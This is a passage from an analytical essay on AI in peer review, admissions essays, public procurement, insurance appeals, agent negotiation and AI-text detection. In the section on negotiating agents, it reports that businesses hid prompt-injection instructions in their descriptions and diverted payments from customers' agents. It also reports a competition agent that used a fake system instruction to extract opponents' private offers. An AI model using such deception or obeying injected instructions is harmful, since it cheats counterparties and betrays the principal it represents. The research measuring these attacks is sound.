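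The average scores were 3.31 under the ban on AI and 3.32 without it, on a scale from 1 to 6. ICML accepted 27.0% and 26.5% of the papers, respectively. Reviews were about 7% longer when the rules allowed AI.

However, many reviewers ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under it admitted using a model. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on reviews by people randomly assigned to one rule or the other. It classed 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% without it, so the ban changed only about 13 reviews in 100. If AI assistance raises a score by 0.25 points on ICLR's scale, or about 0.14 on ICML's shorter one, the ban would lower the average score by about 0.02, too little for the experiment to detect. The experiment does show that such a ban makes almost no difference to which papers are accepted.

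At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's reviews, and 18,946 of them received private suggestions for improving vague, mistaken or rude comments. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the model Llama. When the system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

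Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, although these all came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers whose reviews were selected for feedback and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that is not statistically significant. Better-written reviews did not noticeably change the decisions. (Some reviewers pasted in the suggested wording, so a few of the AI-assisted reviews in the study by Sharma and colleagues may owe their AI text to the conference's own tool.)

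AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and commissioned official AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced a clearly labelled AI review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. The system examined each paper in stages, ran code to check the mathematics, searched for related work and criticised its own draft. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

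In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI's biggest advantages were in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points people hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents also thought it made more technical errors and overemphasised minor issues more. Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to respond, so those with strong opinions may be over-represented.

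The most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance badly. In a test with planted flaws, the system caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of flaws concerning a paper's significance. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews that people write with AI assistance also spend more space on summary and less on originality. A conference that has to choose the best third of its papers needs good judgement of novelty and significance.

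### Do reviews still sort good papers from bad?

Reviews still separate better papers from worse ones, but less well than they did a few years ago. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ICLR's first-round scores and simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average score. They define a paper's quality as the rating it would get from a very large number of reviewers.

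| | Reviewed papers | Correlation between two reviews of a paper | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Papers in the top tenth that the conference rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

In the simulation for 2027, the typical accepted paper is better than 75% of submissions, and the typical rejected paper is better than 38%. Yet a second set of reviewers would choose only 47% of the accepted papers again, compared with 32% for a lottery.

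The data don't test whether AI caused the decline. The share of deserving papers fell by 5.4 points in 2027, and two changes at ICLR account for 4.7 of those points. Papers received fewer reviews that year, about 3.1 each instead of 3.9, and the scale had four levels instead of six.

AI doesn't explain the earlier decline particularly well either. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of 8s (a clear acceptance) fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, while the share of 1s and 3s stayed near a third. AI-assisted reviews cluster in the middle of the scale, so they could have reduced the share of 8s, but they should also have reduced the share of low scores, unless the papers were getting worse at the same time.

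These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm AI-generated reviews could do. If the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that were AI-generated had contained no information, each paper would have had about 3.1 useful reviews instead of 3.9. That is the same reduction as in 2027, which Arbuzov and colleagues estimate lowers the share of deserving papers by about three percentage points. The actual loss was probably smaller because the AI scores predicted decisions to some extent, but a weak paper that happened to get a lenient AI review would still have had an unfair advantage.

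## What admissions essays still tell universities

Selective American universities ask applicants for essays as well as grades and test scores. The Common App, an application form many of them share, asks for a personal essay of 250 to 650 words, and some universities add their own questions. Conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, but universities keep applications private, so most of the evidence comes from a few institutions that gave researchers access. Nearly all of it concerns human readers.

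### What essays were worth before AI

The best evidence that essays helped universities choose comes from Denmark. Danish degree programmes fill some places by school grades alone and others using measures such as essays, tests, CVs or interviews. In *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device*, Gandil and Leuven (2022) compared applicants just above and just below each cutoff, who differ in little except whether they got an offer. They estimated that 49.8% of the last people admitted on grades finished the programme, compared with 51.7% of the last admitted by the second route.

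An essay requirement can produce better students in two ways. Readers may pick better people from the same applicants, which Gandil and Leuven call screening. Or people who aren't very keen may not bother to write an essay, which they call sorting. Every applicant is considered on grades, but on average only 40% also apply by the second route. If those 40% do better even when admitted on grades, the reason must be sorting. For all the criteria together, sorting explained the whole advantage. The table shows how many percentage points each criterion added to programme completion, with an asterisk for results significant at the 5% level.

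| Criterion | Sorting | Screening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | +0.3 | +3.5* | +3.8* |
| Test | +10.1* | −0.5 | +9.6* |
| CV | +4.9* | −2.0 | +2.9* |
| Interview | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

The data don't settle whether essays help through screening or sorting. When criteria are considered separately, essays look like the only one that helped readers choose between applicants. But programmes usually combine several criteria, and when Gandil and Leuven allowed for interactions between them, the essay's screening effect disappeared (−0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way) and the benefit appeared in sorting instead (+9.0 points). They attribute the benefit to screening in their abstract and to sorting in their conclusion.

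If admissions essays were useful because they took effort to write, as in Spence's signaling theory, AI removes the benefit by removing the effort. If readers learned something from the content, the effect of AI depends on how it changes the content.

American essays contained information, but universities already had much of it. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which simple features of an essay's style accounted for 44% of the variation in applicants' scores on the SAT, the main American admissions test. Similar features also predicted household income and final college grades. A reader who admires an applicant's style may therefore be counting her test score twice, or rewarding her parents' income. Richer families could also hire essay coaches and editors.

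### Why better essays can be harder to rank

Alvero and colleagues also asked whose style AI writes in. They took 143,156 essays by Latino applicants to the University of California and 10,619 by applicants to a private university's engineering school, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write more than 25,000 answers to the same questions. They measured 76 features of each text, such as how often it used verbs. The AI essays varied less than the human ones. The researchers then matched each AI essay with the human essay whose mix of features was most similar and looked at who had written it. Overall, AI wrote most like applicants from privileged backgrounds, such as those with college-educated parents. It also tended to write more like men, but that result changed with the method.

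AI essays also repeat each other's ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. AI wrote the whole essay in these comparisons, whereas a real applicant can supply her own story. But AI help with ideas can also reduce variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a model's ideas made stories individually better but more similar to each other.

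To see why this can make ranking harder, suppose a reader's scores are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. Two applicants would write essays that deserve a 5 and a 7 without help, and the reader puts them in the right order 92% of the time. With AI, the essays deserve an 8 and an 8.5. Both have improved, but the reader now gets the order right only 64% of the time. (If AI helped the stronger applicant more, the gap would widen and the reader would learn more.)

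*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ideas that AI leaves out are simply bad ones. It measured how far each human essay strayed from the ideas that GPT-5-mini repeatedly gave in answer to the same question. Essays that strayed one standard deviation further came from applicants whose SAT scores were, on average, 0.10 standard deviations higher and whose college grades were 0.05 higher, so unusual ideas weren't a sign of weak applicants. But these links account for only about 1% of the variation in SAT scores and 0.25% of the variation in grades, which is too little to help choose between two applicants.

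### What happened at one master's programme

The most detailed evidence since ChatGPT's release comes from a large American master's programme in public policy, which asks for five essays and has explicitly banned generative AI since 2023. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to it from 2020 to 2025 in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. A commercial detector flagged almost no applicants before ChatGPT, but in 2025 it classed at least one essay as mainly AI-written in 56% of applications. The share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among Americans.

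Isley and colleagues had a language model score every essay on seven qualities and weighted the scores to match the judgement of five admissions officers. By this measure, essays improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially those by international applicants. Most of the improvement was in grammar, style and clarity. Voice, leadership, commitment to public service and how well the essay answered the question improved much less. ChatGPT improved Dutch students' cover letters in a similarly uneven way.

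The AI-written essays were better, but they did not help applicants get in. In 2023 and 2024, each one was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Adjusting for about 400 details of the applications shrinks that gap to 1.5 points, so most of it reflects other differences between applicants. The average AI user submitted 2.3 such essays, so her chance was about 3.5 points lower than that of a similar applicant who wrote her own. It was about 6 points lower than that of someone whose essays were equally good. Weaknesses that the researchers couldn't measure might explain some of these differences.

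The programme did not screen for AI, so any penalty had to come from readers who suspected it. The five officers judged a mixture of human and AI essays. Given one of each, they would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. Suspicion and quality were both rated on six-point scales, and each extra point of suspicion was associated with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, after adjusting for the essay's measured quality and the applicant's record. Once suspicion was taken into account, whether AI had written the essay made no measurable difference to the rating. The detector classified as human-written about a third of the essays that officers thought were probably AI, so some applicants who followed the rules may also have been penalised.

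These results cover who got in, but not how well the students did afterwards. To find out whether universities can still use essays to identify good students, researchers would have to compare essay ratings with later grades for students admitted before and after ChatGPT's release.

### When a model reads the essay

Virginia Tech began using a model as a second reader in autumn 2025. Each applicant writes four short answers. Two people used to score each answer on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and one model score it, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, *FAQs*, 2025). The model only confirms the human score, according to Virginia Tech (2025), and people make all admissions decisions.

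Whether the lower threshold is stricter depends on how widely the model's scores vary. A model that gave every answer a 7 would "confirm" any human score from 5 to 9, and GPT-4o came close to this when it reviewed conference papers. A high rate of agreement would therefore not show that the model reads well. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness. If they compared its scores with past human scores, the test shows whether the model can imitate readers, but not whether those readers chose good students. Essays also changed during the three years the university spent developing the model, so results from earlier essays might not hold for later ones.

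Other institutions use AI differently. Fortune (2025) reports that the University of North Carolina uses it to produce "data points" about essays and transcripts, and that the university told applicants on its website that trained people evaluate every application. AAMC's *AI will now read your medical school application* reports that AI is the first reader of about 5,000 applications a year at the Zucker School of Medicine in New York. A first reader's mistakes matter more than a second reader's if nobody rechecks the applications it ranks low.

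The public policy programme provides a small test of how models score such essays. The weighted model scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average ratings, though the correlation might be lower for officers whose ratings weren't used to set the weights. If the model had overrated AI-written essays, officers should have rated those essays lower than the model's scores predicted. The difference was only 0.03 points out of six, with a margin of error of about 0.2. But this figure is adjusted for officers' suspicions, which could hide some of any bias. Half the essays used to set the weights were also AI-written, which may have corrected some of it.

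Moon and colleagues found that their program for rating creativity gave much higher marks to human essays with unusual ideas, but that this link almost disappeared among AI essays (0.67 against 0.05, in standard deviations). A university that used such a program could mistake varied wording for original thought.

No published study follows AI-assisted essays through a real admissions round in which a model scored them, so nobody knows whether AI–AI bias affects who gets a place. Virginia Tech is well placed to find out because it has both a human and a model score for the same answers. It could check whether the model scores AI-written answers higher than people do, and later which score better predicts students' grades.

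### Giving essays less weight

Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical score in the 2023–24 admissions round. Its dean of admissions, Christoph Guttentag, told The Duke Chronicle (2024) that the reasons were generative AI and paid admissions consultants, and that essays still count. According to Inside Higher Ed, essays had earned one to five points on a 30-point scale. A polished essay can still sway a reader, but without a score the university will find it harder to check how much.

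Other universities have cut the number of essays they require. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Removes Universitywide Essay Question for Fall 2027 Applicants* (2026) reports that Cornell dropped a 350-word essay required of all applicants. Georgia Tech followed the University of Georgia in dropping its additional essays, but 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026) says the aim was to simplify the process, so the decision isn't clear evidence of a reaction to AI. Dropping essays may also bring in more applications. Gandil and Leuven cite a study of American colleges in which requiring an essay reduced applications without improving the share of first-year students who stayed on.

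Interviews and recorded answers are obvious replacements for essays, because applicants can't so easily hand them over to ChatGPT. But in Denmark, interviews raised completion by only 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. AI interviews worked well for call-centre jobs, but a short conversation is much less like three or four years of study than it is like phone work.

### Who gains and who loses

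For an applicant who can't afford a coach, a chatbot offers help that others have long paid for. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) looked for AI text in 81,663 applications to a selective American university between 2020 and 2024. They classed applicants whose application fee was waived for financial need as the poorer group. They estimated that in the 2024 round, AI text made up 10.2% of the average essay in this group and 8.0% in the other. The method is imprecise, since it also found 3% to 5% in earlier rounds, but the increase was larger among poorer applicants.

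AI help doesn't seem to have improved applicants' chances. Among applicants with similar grades and test scores, an essay estimated to be 13% AI text was associated with 22% lower odds of success (admission or a place on the waiting list) for poorer applicants and 11% lower odds for the rest. At each group's average success rate that year, a poorer applicant's chance would fall from 12.3% to 9.8%, and a richer one's from 26.3% to 24.0%. Both drops are between two and three percentage points, but poorer applicants started with worse odds, so they would lose a fifth of their chance while richer applicants would lose less than a tenth.

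Lee and colleagues suspect that readers judge AI use more harshly in poorer applicants, but poorer applicants may also have used it less well. Among applicants whose essays showed signs of AI, the poorer ones wrote slightly shorter essays with a narrower vocabulary, and length alone accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the difference in penalties. *Whose ChatGPT?* (2024) found a similar pattern in coursework, where AI narrowed the writing gap between students from different language backgrounds, but did so more among better-off students. Applicants also have to guess what readers will tolerate. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income applicants whose parents didn't go to college, wants admissions offices to be open about how they look for AI (*AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, 2026).

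Poorer applicants could also suffer if universities stop trusting essays. An essay is one of the few places where a student can explain that her grades fell because she was working nights or looking after a parent. If readers discount everyone's essays, she loses that chance even when she wrote her own. Duke's remaining scores cover curriculum, academics, recommendations and extracurricular activities, and a student with a night job has less time for most of these.

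In the Danish study, admission raised the chance of finishing any degree by 6.8 percentage points for the last applicants admitted by the second route, which looks beyond grades, compared with 2.5 points for the last ones admitted on grades. The two groups did about equally well once admitted, but among those turned away, applicants by the second route did worse. However, these figures cover all the alternative criteria together, and tests and CVs stood out, not essays.

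## Procurement, insurance claims and bargaining between AI agents

A university usually judges an applicant's essay without asking her about it, but a government department can question a bidder, a doctor can dispute an insurer's refusal, and a buyer and seller can exchange repeated offers. These exchanges can recover some of the information that AI-written text hides, but they can also multiply until they waste everyone's time.

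Take the employer from the cover-letter example, who thinks an applicant has a 50% chance of being able. Suppose she asks a question that 90% of able applicants and 30% of weak ones can answer. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer raises her estimate to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

But if weak applicants can get the answer from a chatbot and are also right 90% of the time, her estimate stays at 50%. A follow-up question therefore helps only if the answer depends on something a chatbot can't supply, such as a working factory or a medical test result. Meanwhile, each side has a reason to keep replying as long as another message might gain it enough to justify the effort of writing it, and language models have made that effort very small.

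### How buyers score a tender

Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend the equivalent of about 13% of economic output buying goods and services, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Fewer bidders can make public contracts harder for businesses and taxpayers*. For a large purchase, a public buyer typically publishes a tender, which describes what it needs and invites suppliers to bid. The Government Commercial Agency's *How to evaluate bids* explains that British evaluators usually score price and quality, and that tender documents should state how much each counts.

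Suppose a council gives up to 40 points for price, 40 for a written plan and 20 for track record. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and a bid 10% higher gets 36.4 (40 / 1.1). A new firm with an excellent plan bids £1.1 million, and an established firm with a mediocre plan bids £1 million.

| | New firm | Established firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 36.4 | 40 |
| Track record | 8 | 16 |
| Plan, without AI | 36 | 20 |
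| **Total without AI** | **80.4** | **76** |
| Plan, with AI | 36 | 36 |
| **Total with AI** | **80.4** | **92** |

The plan is still worth 40 points in the tender documents, but it no longer affects the result. Price now accounts for two-thirds of the points that can separate the bidders, and track record for one-third. Employers on Freelancer.com could start giving letters less weight within a month, whereas public buyers are expected to apply the weights they have published.

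The council has made a worse choice only if the plans previously showed who would do the work well. The established firm may simply have lacked a good bid writer. *PPN 017* (2025), a UK Government policy note for central government that dates from 2023, allows suppliers to use AI in their bids and advises buyers to consider the risks much as they would if a supplier had hired a bid writer. Buyers can ask whether a supplier used AI, but they should not score the answer. Speakers at a panel run by techUK (2025), the British technology trade association, made the same comparison and were concerned about whether the supplier could deliver what it had promised.

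To find that out, the UK Government suggests site visits, presentations and clarification questions. Site visits should be the most informative, since a supplier can use a model to answer written questions and prepare a presentation. Asking for supporting documents may not be enough either. Robles (2026) reports on an American payment dispute in which an appeals board found that the contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents.

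### More bids, and AI to read them

Extra applications are mostly a burden to employers, but extra bids can save a government money. The OECD regards contracts with only one bidder as a warning sign, Nordqvist notes. Suppose suppliers' prices for a job are spread evenly between £100,000 and £200,000. With *n* bidders, the lowest price averages

£100,000 + £100,000 / (*n* + 1).

If each bid is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between £100,000 and £200,000, a second bidder lowers the expected lowest bid from £150,000 to about £133,000. A twenty-first bidder lowers it by only about £200, which may not cover the cost of reading the extra bid.

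AI is therefore most useful to buyers when it attracts suppliers to tenders that few would otherwise enter. J-PAL's *Scaling AI in Public Procurement to Enhance Competition and Performance* describes a randomised trial of this idea in Chile. One AI assistant helps public buyers write clearer tenders, and another helps suppliers, especially small ones, understand the requirements and prepare bids. The researchers will measure how many suppliers take part, among other outcomes.

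In the United States, George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) describes rising numbers of proposals and overstretched evaluators. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that officials are planning a government-wide response to the large number of AI-generated replies to market research, the questions an agency asks companies before it writes a tender.

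Buyers also use AI. The American cities of Tempe and Murray City draft tenders with language models, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026). US Special Operations Command told bidders for one contract that it might use AI to summarise proposals, check that they met the requirements, and point out possible strengths, weaknesses and risks, but that officials would make all final decisions.

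*Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, an article from Burr & Forman, a law firm that represents contractors, objects that when a buyer weighs quality against price, the decision rests almost entirely on strengths and weaknesses. The command's system also doesn't save its reports, so a losing bidder couldn't check them for mistakes. In a January 2026 case, another company complained that an agency had replaced human evaluators with AI, but it dropped the argument, apparently because it had no way to prove the claim. As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule covered the use of AI in evaluating bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

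Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has tested a model as a second reader. Two officers normally rate a supplier's case study of past work from 1 to 5, and the agency accepts their ratings if they are no more than a point apart. iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews* gives the results for 268 past applications:

| | Two officers | One officer and the model |
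|---|---|---|
| Ratings within one point | 81% | 84% |
| Average difference | 0.92 points | 0.76 points |

The agency plans to pair one officer with the model and bring in two officers when the pair disagree. If the first officer's rating still counts in those cases, each case study would need about 1.16 human ratings on average instead of 2.

As with Virginia Tech's second reader, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the model judges case studies well. Suppose officers give 40% of case studies a 3, 20% each a 2 or a 4, and 10% each a 1 or a 5, but rate so inconsistently that one officer's rating doesn't help predict another's. Two officers would then be within a point of each other 66% of the time and differ by 1.2 points on average. A model that gave everything a 3 would be within a point of an officer 80% of the time and differ by 0.8 points on average. The correlation between the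 model's ratings and the officers' would expose such a model. The agency measured it, but iTnews doesn't report the figure. The gap between 81% and 84% could easily be due to chance in a sample of 268. The agency planned a larger test on 6,448 applications.

### Insurance claims and appeals

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, called prior authorization. They can also refuse to pay a claim after the treatment. Because the doctor or patient can then appeal, insurance is the clearest case of people using AI to write appeals against automated decisions.

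KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning. That figure covers many tasks and kinds of software, so it doesn't mean that 84% use language models to reject claims. The survey dates from 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, so the share may well have risen. Hospitals and doctors use AI to prepare their side of the case, and patients have tools of their own. The newsletter AI Healthcare Insider credits the patients' tools with overturning more than 1,000 denials, although that number doesn't show how often such appeals succeed.

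In *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) examined 21 AI tools and found insurers speeding up denials while doctors generated appeals, BenefitsPRO (2026) reports. They worry that AI will "supercharge" a process that already produces many wrongful denials, because insurers can review more requests when each review costs less. Many insurers also don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*.

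Even a documented accuracy figure could be misleading. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Mello said that AI trained on the decisions of a bad human system may copy its faults. Suppose reviewers refused 20 of 100 past requests, 8 of them wrongly. A model that reproduced every decision would score 100% against the records while repeating all 8 wrongful refusals.

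The cost of an appeal also affects which disputes are worth pursuing. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) puts the average cost to a medical practice of dealing with a denial at $25. At that cost, an appeal with a one-in-four chance of success is worth making only for claims above $100. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the threshold falls to $4. Insurers can make a similar calculation about which claims to review, so both sides have reason to dispute smaller sums. At $1 per appeal, total spending on appeals would still rise if their number grew more than 25-fold.

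The article argues that insurers and doctors both profit from this escalation while the health system's total costs rise. *The AI Arms Race* (Pennic, 2026) reports a similar warning from PHTI, an institute that evaluates health technology. But a disputed payment can't enrich both sides, so if both do profit, the money has to come from somewhere else, such as lower staff costs or higher premiums.

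Easier appeals could also discourage wrongful denials. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims of $400 each, and every appeal succeeds. The insurer keeps $36,000 if doctors appeal 10 of the denials, but only $4,000 if they appeal 90, and it may then decide that wrongful denials aren't worth the trouble.

An appeal that adds a missing test result gives the reviewer a reason to change the decision, but one that only restates the request more forcefully just adds reading. Counts of denials and successful appeals don't show which kind doctors are sending, because insurers may also give way to avoid the expense of arguing. To find out, researchers would need independent doctors to judge a sample of the original requests.

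### Agents that negotiate for both sides

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to bargain with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). If agents lower the cost of finding and agreeing on a match, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, they could handle many more exchanges.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can get missing information by asking for it. In the larger version of the simulation, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as tacos and live music, and her agent had to ask about anything the listings left out. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. A customer who wanted live music and paid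 $15 for a meal that usually costs $20 would gain $25 if the restaurant had it and lose $15 if it didn't.

When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than a customer who picked the cheapest business with the right menu without knowing its features, so the models' questions did obtain useful information.

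However, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw.

Agents also took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. If the competing offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing, so the test is stronger evidence that agents don't wait for alternatives than that they reject better ones. But where later offers are better, businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their prices. A tender with a deadline avoids this problem because the buyer compares all the bids at the end.

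Some businesses in the simulation cheated by claiming false awards or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Hidden instructions often diverted every payment when the customer's agent was GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, to write the best instructions for a negotiating agent. The 278 entrants' agents held 180,098 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The agents ran on the same model, so the results show the effect of the instructions.

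Agents told to be warm and friendly did better overall because they reached more agreements. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant ones earned more. Long conversations were strongly associated with failure, although difficult negotiations may take longer. Forcefulness may also help in other settings. In the bargaining games in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), custom-built statistical agents gained more than people or language models by making aggressive offers, even though the other players often rejected those offers.

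One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition got its opponents to reveal information they meant to hide. It sent them a fake system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final, and promised that it wouldn't see the reply. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which would matter more to a company that had to deal with the same supplier again.

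### Does the stronger model get a better price?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost and only the buyer was told the budget. The negotiation ended after 30 rounds if the two sides hadn't agreed.

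To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing. DeepSeek-R1 served as the strong model:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Amount paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
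| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. The last column understates sellers' losses because it compares prices, not profits. Suppose an item costs the seller $70 and would sell for $94 between equal agents, for a profit of $24. A price 14.1% lower is about $81, which cuts the profit to about $11. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from few negotiations, and because the most expensive items, such as houses, make up most of the dollar totals.

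Weaker models also made mistakes that had little to do with their opponents' skill. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

Some agents with large budgets told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. Other agents, mostly weak models with small budgets, kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

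In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent for each of them traded with a budget of $100 and no human intervention. In the round whose deals the employees later carried out, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its employee already owned.

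Anthropic also ran three simulated rounds. In two of them, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Among items that sold at least twice across the four rounds, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of 12% to 13% of the $20.05 average price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

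Once the analysis controlled for sellers' asking prices, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on how often items sold or on their prices. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions in this market, although few employees are likely to have worked as hard on their instructions as the competition's entrants did. Like the gate tax that Laurito and colleagues describe, the advantage of a better model gives people a reason to pay for one whenever others have one. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

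The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had each model once in the two mixed rounds, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, though 28 people are too few to show that nobody noticed. These employees also saw the results of all four rounds before they answered, whereas a customer in a real market would see only her own agent's deal.

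## Can detection, disclosure or limits stop the race?

Conferences, universities and funders have tried two kinds of remedy. Some forbid certain uses of AI and punish the people they catch. Others accept that senders will use the tools, and limit applications, charge for them, or ask for something a model can't supply. (Receivers can also reduce a judging model's preference for AI text with better instructions or votes among models, but neither brings back information that the text has lost.)

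### When a detector flags honest people

A text detector is a program that has learned, from many examples, which patterns of words are more common in AI text than in human text. It gives each new text a score, often a probability, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold above which a text counts as AI. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more people who wrote their own.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people who break a rule against AI text and wrongly flags 1% of those who keep it. A funder runs it on 10,000 submissions:

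| | One sender in ten breaks the rule | One in a hundred does |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest senders flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of flagged senders who are innocent | 9% | 52% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has so many honest senders that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the rule-breakers it catches. A flag is therefore weaker evidence when more people follow the rule. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would lower the share of flags that are wrong from 52% to about 10%. Adding a second, independent check of equal accuracy would instead lower it to about 1%, but another detector trained on similar text would tend to make the same mistakes.

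The false alarm rate also depends on what the rule allows. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI when a model had only polished them. Detectors may therefore rarely flag people who used no AI but still wrongly flag people who used it as permitted.

### The rejections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. In 2026, authors in this track could use AI in their research, but they could use it in the paper itself only for copy-editing and similarly small changes, and they had to attest that they had complied. The chairs then checked the submissions with Pangram's detector, which was also used in the scan of ICLR 2026. They rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence of human work on another 123, according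 to NeurIPS (2026).

The detector divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each passage that it thinks has more than a 75% chance of containing AI text. The paper's score is the share of passages flagged, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. The chairs worried that a few AI sentences could get a long passage flagged, and tried shorter ones:

| Length of passage | Papers scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
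|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

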